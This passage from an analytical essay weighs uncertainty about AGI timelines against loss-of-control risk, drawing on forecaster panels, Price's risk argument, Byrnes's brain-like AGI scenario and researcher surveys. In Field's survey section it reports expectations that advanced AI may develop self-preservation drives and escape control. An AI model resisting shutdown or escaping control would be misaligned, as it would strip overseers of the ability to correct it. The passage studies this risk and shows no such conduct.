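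When Russell said in December 2025 that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", he was not backing away from a failed prediction. Critics had mocked people who work on AI safety for thinking AGI was just around the corner. Obsolete reports that some of those interviewed for the same *MIT Technology Review* article replied that this had never been essential to their case. That is true of Russell, but less true of anyone who wants emergency measures within two years, because the case for those measures depends heavily on when AGI arrives.

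Nobody knows how large *L* is, but experience so far doesn't suggest it is small. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and its powers to restrict a general-purpose model were due to start in August 2026, more than five years later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 why a machine with the right goal would accept correction, but ten years later nobody has a dependable way to give a machine that goal.

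Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive makes waiting look worse. Figures that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in spring 2026 imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Suppose the work needed to prevent loss of control takes 24 years. If people begin in 2026, they finish in 2050, with roughly a 40% chance that AGI arrives first. That chance rises to about 60% if they wait until 2041, because they then finish in 2065.

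This arithmetic somewhat overstates the value of starting early, because it counts a year of research in 2026 as equal to a year in 2045. Researchers in 2045 would have better tools and could experiment on systems much closer to AGI, so a late year may well be worth several early ones. The case for starting early is stronger for work that can't be hurried, such as negotiating a treaty or training a generation of specialists.

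### How far a forecast can be trusted

Russell also often cites how physicists misjudged nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, said that anyone who expects a source of power from transforming atoms "is talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. In March 1939 Szilard found that uranium gives off the neutrons such a reaction needs, and in 1945 atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

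The Rutherford case is a single anecdote, so it is limited evidence about AI. Plenty of experts have dismissed a technology and been right, but those stories are rarely retold. Others have been far too hopeful, such as the physicists who have expected fusion power stations within a few decades since the 1950s. The Rutherford case does show that an expert's confidence can be very weak evidence, which is a reason to be very uncertain about when AGI will arrive, but not to expect it early. The change was also less sudden than it sounds, since the bomb came twelve years after his remark.

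Recent forecasts of AGI are better evidence of how unreliable such dates are. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, describes how the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought very advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and people with long ones saw no sign of it in the next 30. In 2016, a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036 was a bold enough claim that one essay spent 8,500 words defending it. By April 2025, most forecasts, including those of traditional sceptics, put advanced AI three to twenty years away. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with long timelines. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

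Toner thinks the old debate over whether to prepare for AGI made sense. People should prepare for an enormously important technology if it might come within a couple of decades, but preparing is a waste if it won't. She argues that few people still hold the old sceptical position, since today's sceptics have roughly the timelines that alarmists had in 2016. She told Obsolete that even if AGI were possible only at some point in the next 30 years, "a lot of people" should be working on it.

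One reader of Toner's essay objected that timelines had shortened only among the people she knows in technology. When someone recently asked a room full of leading computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and said not in their lifetimes. The reader was right to question whose forecasts get counted. But AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers far beyond Toner's circle, and their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence also moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023.

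If AGI forecasts can move by decades within a few years, a plan that relies on AGI arriving in 2027 or only after 2050 is fragile. Forecasts can also move later, as they did slightly in late 2025. A person who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving after 2045 also gives it a 20% chance of arriving sooner, and has to plan for that too.

### A new method with little warning

Many sceptics think that LLMs will never become AGI and that something else will have to replace them, and they generally offer this as reassurance. In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if its designers copy how the brain works, accepted this premise but found it frightening.

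Byrnes regards the human cortex as a single learning method repeated about a hundred million times. The design of the whole brain has to fit into some 25,000 genes, along with the design of the rest of the body, so it can't be very complicated. With that one design, people went from hunting on the savannah to building rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple recipe for general intelligence exists, that LLMs don't have it, and that somebody will eventually find it.

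LLMs became useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a good human player took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to follow the same pattern. The new method would seem good only for toy problems for a long time, and then going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research. He thinks that research could take anywhere from almost no time to two years. He also guesses that training would need no more than one gaming graphics card.

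If he is right, much of today's preparation is misdirected. He estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance assume that LLMs will develop smoothly into superintelligence. Governments that monitor giant data centres would miss a system that tens of thousands of people could train. He thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, and he doesn't think the exact date matters much, since people routinely plan 25 years ahead for pensions and the climate.

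The numbers are the weakest part of Byrnes's argument. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If each corresponds to one byte of a model's parameters, the model needs 100 terabytes of memory. A top gaming card holds about 32 gigabytes, so the model would need about 3,000 cards. The comparison is crude, and Byrnes argues for a much lower figure, but a single card seems to be at the extreme low end of the range. Very profitable inventions also rarely go undiscovered for long and then appear suddenly. Byrnes grants this but offers counterexamples, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin.

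He also compared the search to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize, and suggested that its proof might turn out to be short and elegant. But the proof that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 is enormously long. Alpöge found it using Anthropic's models, which is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view that LLMs can't go far beyond what people already know because they imitate people. Byrnes expected LLMs to remain useful tools but to contribute little to finding their own replacement. That now looks doubtful, and if they do help to find it, it could come sooner than he thought.

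A different objection is that people who doubt LLMs will lead to AGI have little reason to worry now, because neuroscientists have studied the brain for over a century without working out how it produces intelligence and may need another. This affects when AGI is likely to arrive, but Byrnes's best point is about how much warning there will be. If AGI arrives in 2055 through gradual improvement, engineers will have had decades of practice on weaker systems of the same kind, but if it comes from a surprise discovery in 2054, they will have had almost none. Doubt about LLMs is therefore reassuring only to someone who also believes that whatever replaces them will develop slowly. Yann LeCun, whose company is looking for a replacement, believes it will. Many other people who share his doubts about LLMs have never said how quickly they expect a replacement to develop.

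### What experts expect if progress is slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of its LEAP panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panellists estimated how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered twice, once supposing that AI progress up to 2030 is slow and once supposing that it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. These are the median expert's answers:

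| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

People who doubt near-term AGI expect something close to the slow scenario, and the median expert still gives that scenario a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe this century. Nearly all of that risk falls after 2030, which makes sense because "slow" describes only the next few years, and AGI could still arrive in 2045 or 2070.

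Most people are unsure which scenario they are in, so they need to combine the two rows. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is

$$10\% \times p + 2\% \times (1-p) = 2\% + 8\% \times p.$$

Doubting that progress will be rapid lowers the estimated risk considerably but doesn't eliminate it. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance gets an overall risk of 6%. Cutting that chance to 5%, a tenth as much, only reduces the risk to 2.4%, and even someone certain that progress will be slow gets 2%.

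The world doesn't have to be either slow or rapid, of course. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive who writes about technology, quotes an earlier LEAP result in which the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that reality was closest to rapid progress, and 28% to say slow. That leaves about half for something in between. These are predictions of other people's opinions, but suppose they could serve as probabilities, and that the risk in the middle scenario lies somewhere between 2% and 10%. The total for 2100 is then

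$$0.28 \times 2\% + 0.49 \times 2\% + 0.23 \times 10\% \approx 3.8\%$$

at the lower end, and about 7.8% at the upper end, where the middle scenario is as dangerous as the rapid one. Combining medians in this way is only approximate.

The panel's figures include misuse, such as a pandemic started with an AI-designed pathogen, so the risk from loss of control alone must be smaller, though nobody can tell from these answers how much smaller. The figures also leave out outcomes in which people lose control and survive, which is how gradual disempowerment might well end. People are also bad at judging small probabilities, and a panellist who wrote 0.08% would probably struggle to explain why it wasn't 0.8%.

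Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt, which is the lead-time argument again. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, since some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

Smaller accidents seem likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the general public 35%. The experts thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance of one by then. Panellists most often named cyberattacks and AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure as the causes, and neither requires AGI.

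### Whether a two per cent risk is worth attention

The philosopher Huw Price thinks a sceptic who accepts the 2% but doesn't worry about it is making a mistake in risk management. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the true figure was nearer one in 100.

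For a technology that might endanger the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit, at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. The lowest figure in the LEAP answers, 0.08% by 2030, is one in 1,250. That is 80 times NASA's target and 8,000 times Price's limit. (A flight lasts a few hours and the forecast covers more than four years, so the comparison is loose, but it would have to be very loose indeed to change the result.)

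The same principle means that someone must be extremely sure to set the risk aside but needs only a decent case to take it seriously. Price notes that courts also apply an unequal burden of proof, demanding more of the prosecution than of the defence.

One objection is that this would let anyone halt anything by imagining a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general and that any practical answer has to rely on expert judgement. But he replies that the probabilities in this case are far from tiny, and that the people warning of the risk include some of the field's leading scientists. The LEAP answers, which came two years later, support him on the size of the probabilities. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than one in fifty. Still, his principle doesn't determine how much anyone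 should spend or whether a given project would reduce the risk at all.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known dismissal of worries about a distant AGI is a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng in 2015, that they are like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Brookings repeated it in July 2025 when it argued that policymakers should put most of their effort elsewhere.

Comparing AGI risk to overpopulation on Mars makes worry seem premature because overpopulation there is remote and would also be easy to handle. A colony would fill up over decades, everybody could see it coming, and people could stop sending settlers. Loss of control of a capable AI system may be neither remote nor easy to handle. In *Human Compatible*, Russell replies that the comparison leaves out what people are doing now. Nobody is about to ship billions of people to Mars, but companies are investing heavily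 in building AGI. He thinks a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat after arriving.

Russell's argument is stronger, though Ng's remark was more reasonable in 2015 than it is now. AI systems then could hardly hold a conversation, and safety researchers had little to test. Brookings still wrote in 2025 that there was "plenty of time", because AI agents were so far from being able to do AI research. That reason was out of date within about a year, so people who rely on such reasons for waiting need to keep checking them.

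In practice the two sides were already fairly close, and their remaining disagreement was about budgets. Brookings wanted work on the misalignment of existing systems to continue, partly because it might give clues to the larger problem.

### Whether early work does any good

A better objection than Ng's is that engineers can't fix a system that doesn't exist, and their work may be useless if they guess wrongly about its design. This has already happened to some extent. Language models understand instructions better than Russell and his critics expected of machines in 2019, so research on crude misreadings of instructions matters less than it seemed to then.

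Byrnes's scenario strengthens the objection. If a new method is going to replace LLMs, much current safety research will become outdated in the same way, so it is inconsistent to use his argument to demand early action and then spend all the money on studying chatbots. He suggests studying how human brains come by their motives, because brains are available for study now, but this helps only if the next method resembles a brain.

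Some early work would still be useful if AI methods changed. The off-switch result depends on how sure a machine is of what people want, however engineers build the machine. Secure places to test dangerous systems, rules about who must report an accident, and a supply of trained researchers would be useful with almost any design. Szilard also took a small precaution while he was still ignorant of most of the physics. In 1936, about three years before he knew that uranium would work, he assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

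Governments may have to act before they are ready, even if AGI is far off. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That didn't count as such a restriction because both models had already been released. Officials making these decisions need tests and thresholds worked out beforehand, and those take years to get right.

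People who are already worried about AGI disagree about which timeline to plan for. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* argues that most of them should concentrate on the possibility that AGI comes soon, even if they think it may well come late, because fewer people have prepared for an early arrival, it is probably more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like the present one. This advice is sound for someone who gives an early date a substantial chance, but much weaker for someone who gives it 5%, since slower work such as basic theory then looks better because it has time to produce results.

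### Whether distant risks draw attention from present harms

AI already does harm through biased decisions, fake pornography and misinformation, and many critics think talk of extinction distracts from these harms. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price answers that people can care about both, and that regulators will have to. Following Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, he adds that decisions made now can limit people's later choices.

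In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious each harm would be.

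The headlines about catastrophic risks raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Whichever headlines people read, they thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

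In the second experiment, however, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051, against 0.05). In the larger third experiment, with 4,800 people, ratings rose slightly, but the rise could easily be due to chance. It is reasonable to give the larger experiment more weight, but a small distraction effect remains possible.

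The experiments also measured something narrower than what the critics fear. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the public has had years of such coverage. More importantly, the critics mostly worry about money, researchers' careers and parliamentary time. Spending these on one risk leaves less for others, even though a person can be very concerned about several risks at once. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

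The conflict over money is mildest when one measure serves both purposes. A rule requiring AI companies to monitor their agents during tests and report any break-in within hours would have helped Hugging Face in July 2026. It would also have helped researchers who study loss of control, because such reports are among their best evidence.

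## How many researchers hold both views

It is hard to establish how many researchers doubt that AGI is near and also worry about losing control of AI. Most surveys ask about progress and risk separately and report a percentage for each, and no one seems to have published a table comparing respondents' dates for AGI with their estimates of the risk. The published figures do put limits on the answer. Mild versions of both views are common, and at least half the respondents in one small survey must have held both. Very few researchers reject the idea that AGI is inevitable and also name human extinction as their greatest worry about AI.

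### What two percentages can show

Suppose that 60% of researchers doubt that AGI is near and 50% worry about loss of control. Of every 100 people, 40 don't share the doubt. Even if all 40 are worried, they account for only 40 of the 50 worriers, so the other ten must hold both views. The overlap could also be as high as 50, if every worrier is a doubter. In general, if *a*% of a group hold one view and *b*% hold another,

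$$\max(0,\; a+b-100) \;\leq\; \text{percentage holding both} \;\leq\; \min(a,b).$$

The calculation works only when both percentages describe the same people. In one survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI, and in another, 51% saw a serious risk of losing control. These figures don't show that at least 27% of researchers hold both views, because the second survey may have included far fewer doubters and the first may have included few people worried about control. If only 40% of the second survey's respondents doubted scaling, for example, the lower limit for that group would be zero. The 27% figure would be roughly right only if both samples represented the same population at about the same time.

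### Doubt and caution in the AAAI survey

The 76% comes from a community survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society. The survey accompanied a report on the future of the field, which a panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. The report covers 17 topics (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds worked mainly at universities, and just over half were in North America.

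The respondents who doubted scaling rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that enlarging current approaches would produce AGI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, quote another answer from the same survey. Asked to choose, 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. Together the two answers give

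$$76 + 77 - 100 = 53.$$

At least 53% of those who answered both questions therefore doubted that scaling would produce AGI and put acceptable risk ahead of pursuing it. The share can't be higher than 76%, and it would be about 59% if the two answers were unrelated.

A majority of these respondents were both doubtful and cautious, but their answers are imperfect measures of doubt about near-term AGI and worry about loss of control. A respondent who doubts scaling may still expect a new method to produce AGI within ten years. Respondents may also prefer an acceptable level of risk for reasons other than fear of losing control, such as concern about discrimination by hiring software or a belief that pursuing AGI wastes money.

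The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 82% of respondents wanted AGI to be under public control if private companies develop it, so at least 58% must have wanted this while doubting scaling. This doesn't show that they worried about loss of control, because public control concerns who is in charge of a system, and a government could own one that it couldn't switch off.

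On the other question, 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. At least 46 of every 100 respondents therefore both doubted scaling and opposed the pause, which is most of the 76 who doubted scaling. Between 6 and 30 of every 100 doubted scaling without opposing the pause. Wanting AI to be safe is different from wanting to stop work on it, and in early 2025 stopping was much less popular.

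All these sums assume that the same people answered both questions, but they may not have, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. The chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports that 36% chose public perceptions of AI. The percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety are consistent with a group of about 160 people, or a third of the sample (58.75%, for instance, is exactly 94 out of 160).

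It would therefore be a mistake to combine the answers about AGI with those about ethics and safety, even though they come from one survey. In the ethics and safety group, 75% named misinformation as a pressing ethical challenge, 59% privacy and 49% responsibility. The chapter's summary of the answers doesn't list loss of control among the top concerns, although the chapter's two chairs, one of them Stuart Russell, discuss the danger at some length in the text.

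### How likely researchers think an extreme outcome is

In their October 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked four questions about extreme outcomes. Every respondent received the one about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the team assigned the other three at random.

| Outcome | Answers | Gave it at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run impact, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 38% |
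| AI advances cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 51% |

For the question about long-run impact, respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, so someone who expected it in 2150 could give a 10% chance of disaster as easily as someone who expected it in 2030. The answers are weak evidence of how dangerous respondents thought the next decade would be, but they measure worry about the technology separately from belief that it is close.

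When the question set a 100-year deadline, the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance fell from 47% to 41%. That drop is larger than chance would normally produce in groups of this size, and it suggests some respondents placed a good part of the danger more than a century away.

The 51% figure is stranger, because it means more respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction from loss of control than to extinction from AI in general (47%). Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The gap is small enough to be luck, or it could be a framing effect, if naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine.

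Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for HLMI came 13 years closer, but the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. If researchers worried mainly because they thought HLMI was near, that share should have risen. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, though respondents from the old and new ones had similar opinions.

Other answers fit the combination of doubt and worry fairly well. Grace and colleagues summarised for respondents Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of those asked, 54% said the argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. In another part of the survey, 55% said that people's concerns about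 future risks from AI were due to a large extent or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers evidently see a serious risk themselves but think the public worries for the wrong reasons.

It is possible to squeeze a lower limit on the overlap out of this survey. The respondents' average chance for HLMI by 2027 was 10%. At most a fifth of them can have given it 50% or more, because a larger group would have pushed the average above 10% on its own. So at least 80% thought HLMI would probably not arrive by 2027, and

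$$80 + 38 - 100 = 18.$$

At least 18% therefore doubted that HLMI would arrive within about four years and also gave it a 10% chance or more of an extremely bad result. With the question about inability to control AI, the figure is 31%. (Different respondents answered some of these questions, but the team chose them at random from one sample, so the sum still works approximately.)

The method works only for short horizons such as four years. It guarantees some overlap with the 51% only while the average estimated chance of HLMI is below about 25%, and the average for HLMI by 2047 was 50%. The true overlap is probably well above these minimums. Grace and colleagues asked every respondent about long-run impact and have put the anonymised answers online, so somebody could calculate it.

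### Why 3% and 51% can both be right

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, got a result that looks very different. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI or its uses, and they analyzed 4,260 replies. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Only 3.4% fell under existential risk, which included concerns such as a rogue AI taking over or human extinction.

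Worries about losing control also appear under alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these categories make up at most 8.4%, since some answers may have fallen into more than one.

That is still a small minority, but no worry was common. Malicious use ranked highest at 10.6%, followed by other misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Bias got 4.5% and damage to the environment 1.3%. The 3.4% therefore doesn't show that nearly all researchers are relaxed about extinction, just as the low figures for bias and the environment don't show that they are relaxed about those.

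Asking researchers what worries them most doesn't measure how likely they think a disaster is. For example, a researcher might think AI has a 10% chance of eventually causing human extinction and be almost certain that faked videos will damage the next election. If asked for her greatest worry, she may well answer "fake videos". If 40 out of 100 researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and 37 of those 40 answer as she does, then surveys of the same 100 people could report 40% when asking about likelihood and 3% when asking about the greatest worry.

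Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and the answers support this explanation. Although the survey is known for its extinction figures, false information came first here too, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. More than 30% said the same of every other scenario, including AI systems causing a catastrophe because their goals are wrong.

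A sceptic could answer that anybody who believed in a 10% chance of extinction would name it first, because extinction would matter more than any election. On this view, people give the 10% figure only because they have to put a number on a form. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly argue that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as having privileged knowledge and hides their uncertainty. These criticisms have some merit. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study in which members of the public gave estimates of the risk that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples.

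But people don't usually rank their worries by multiplying probability by the number of deaths. A smoker can know that smoking may well kill him and still worry most about the rent. The 38% to 51% figures probably overstate how much researchers think about extinction, and the 3.4% figure badly understates how many take it seriously when asked.

Researchers can also be optimistic about AI overall and still worry about an extremely bad outcome. In the University College London survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI equalled or outweighed the risks. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of their respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of the whole sample, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

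One respondent, whose answer O'Donovan and colleagues filed under malicious use, worried about how people deploy "way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit", not about a rogue superintelligence like Skynet. A count of researchers who hold both views should leave this person out, because they worry about the misuse of AI that is far from AGI, not about loss of control.

### Comparing the two views in the same people

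The University College London survey comes closest to a published comparison. In it, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% gave existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Even if that 1% applies to everyone who didn't agree, only about 0.5% of the sample combined the two views. Hype was the main worry for 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable, compared with 2% of the others.

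So researchers who doubt that AGI will ever exist seldom name extinction as their greatest worry, which makes sense because people rarely worry most about something they think may never happen. But believing AGI is inevitable doesn't mean expecting it soon. A researcher who expects AGI in 2090 would agree that it is inevitable, and would be among the 5% if extinction worried them most. The comparison therefore can't show how many researchers with long timelines put extinction first.

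Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and two of his figures give the best evidence that many people hold both views. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed that existing methods of machine learning can produce it, so 73% either disagreed or were neutral. And 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in the paper's abstract). The lower limit is

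$$73 + 77 - 100 = 50.$$

At least half the sample, then, were not convinced that current methods lead to AGI but still thought catastrophic risks deserved researchers' concern. This is closer to holding both views than the AAAI answers are, because it concerns catastrophe directly. It is still a mild version, because the 73% includes people with no opinion and a catastrophe could come from misuse rather than loss of control.

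Another of Field's statements was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. At least 19% therefore agreed both with that and with the statement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They may have been thinking of disasters that don't require AGI, such as a pathogen designed with AI's help, or they may have agreed with whatever sounded sensible. By the same arithmetic, at least 20% thought both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Those views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still be serious.

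The statement about distance is less useful for counting doubters because it combines a forecast of when AGI will arrive with a conclusion about whether to worry. A researcher who thinks AGI is 50 years away but well worth worrying about would have to disagree with it, and so would everyone who expects AGI next year. People who hold both views therefore can't be separated from the others who rejected the statement.

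Field found that his respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the second saw AI as an agent that may escape control and tended to expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first group also preferred "shorter timelines", meaning that they wanted AGI to be built sooner. Field did not ask them when they expected it to be built.

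The clusters suggest that the main disagreement about risk is over what kind of thing AI will be, and either view is compatible with any expected date for artificial general intelligence. Of the full sample, 51% expected AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and 35% agreed that people can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly.

Field also thinks some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Only 21% of his respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract misreports the 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation could also arise because people who already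 find the danger plausible read more about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship programme, and their answers alone would be almost enough to produce such a correlation.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about automating AI research. Twenty called it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 16 expressed doubt about explosive growth because of technical limits such as a shortage of computing power. At least 11 of the 25 must therefore have expressed both views.

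Researchers in 17 interviews worried that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it, which is closer to a worry about loss of control. At least eight of them also expressed doubt about an explosion. The combination is therefore common among people who have thought hard about the subject, though a doubt mentioned in a long conversation is weaker than a settled view. Doubting an explosion is also different from doubting that AGI will arrive within ten years.

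The university researchers were less concerned than those at the leading companies and more doubtful of explosive growth. One doctoral student said that academics who raise such scenarios risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If that is common, worried academics may keep quiet in public, and anonymous surveys are a better guide to their opinions than what they say at conferences.

### Who replies

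Most of the people these researchers approached did not take part.

| Source | People approached | People in the results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| Field and colleagues | 182 | 25 | 14% |

(O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everybody who started the questionnaire.)

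The low response rate matters a lot if the people who replied differ from those who didn't. Of every 100 researchers whom Grace and colleagues reached, 15 took part, and about six gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The true share is 6% if none of the other 85 would have given that answer, and 91% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable. If the people who ignored the invitation were half as likely to give that answer as those who accepted it, the true share would be about 22%, which is much lower than the 38% among respondents but still more than a fifth of the field.

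Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias. Only about 10% of their respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of machines smarter than people, so the sample was not filled with enthusiasts for the topic. People in industry were underrepresented, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were about two thirds as likely to reply as the average researcher. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with 10,000 or more citations and 48% of those who had spent over 20 years in their field.

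Self-selection is a bigger problem in the two smaller studies. Field admits that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. For the interviews, he and his colleagues looked for people who had written about self-improving AI, then found others through workshops, professional contacts and recommendations. Their sample can show that some serious researchers hold a combination of views, but not how common that combination is in the field.

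The larger surveys also drew on different populations. Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. O'Donovan and colleagues included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, some of whom may never have had reason to think about HLMI. This probably explains some of the gap between the surveys, though much less than the difference between their questions does.

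### Calls for a slowdown and signed statements

Researchers may have become more willing to slow AI down. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what rate of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 39% a faster one. In a survey reported in November 2026, over half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The break-ins that summer would make such a shift understandable, but the two surveys had different questions and respondents, so comparing them can't show how large any shift was. Support for a slowdown also isn't a guide to a person's timeline, because someone who expects AGI in 2028 has a more urgent reason to want one than someone who expects it in 2060.

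In May 2023, many of the best-known people in AI signed a statement declaring that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement gave no date for AGI, so researchers who thought AGI was very far off could sign it without contradiction. It is good evidence that worry about extinction is respectable among leading scientists, but almost no evidence of how common that worry is, because nobody counted the people who read the statement and declined to sign.

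The same applies to "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,171 employees of AI labs signed in July 2026. They would be 23% of those who could have signed if that group numbered 5,000, but 6% if it numbered 20,000. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen it. But signing a statement about one's own industry takes more conviction than answering an anonymous survey.

Neither list of names can be combined with a survey percentage to estimate how many researchers hold both views. The lab employees are probably the less useful group for this. If they resemble the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, many see a clear path to automated AI research and worry because they expect powerful AI soon.

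## How news coverage merges the two views

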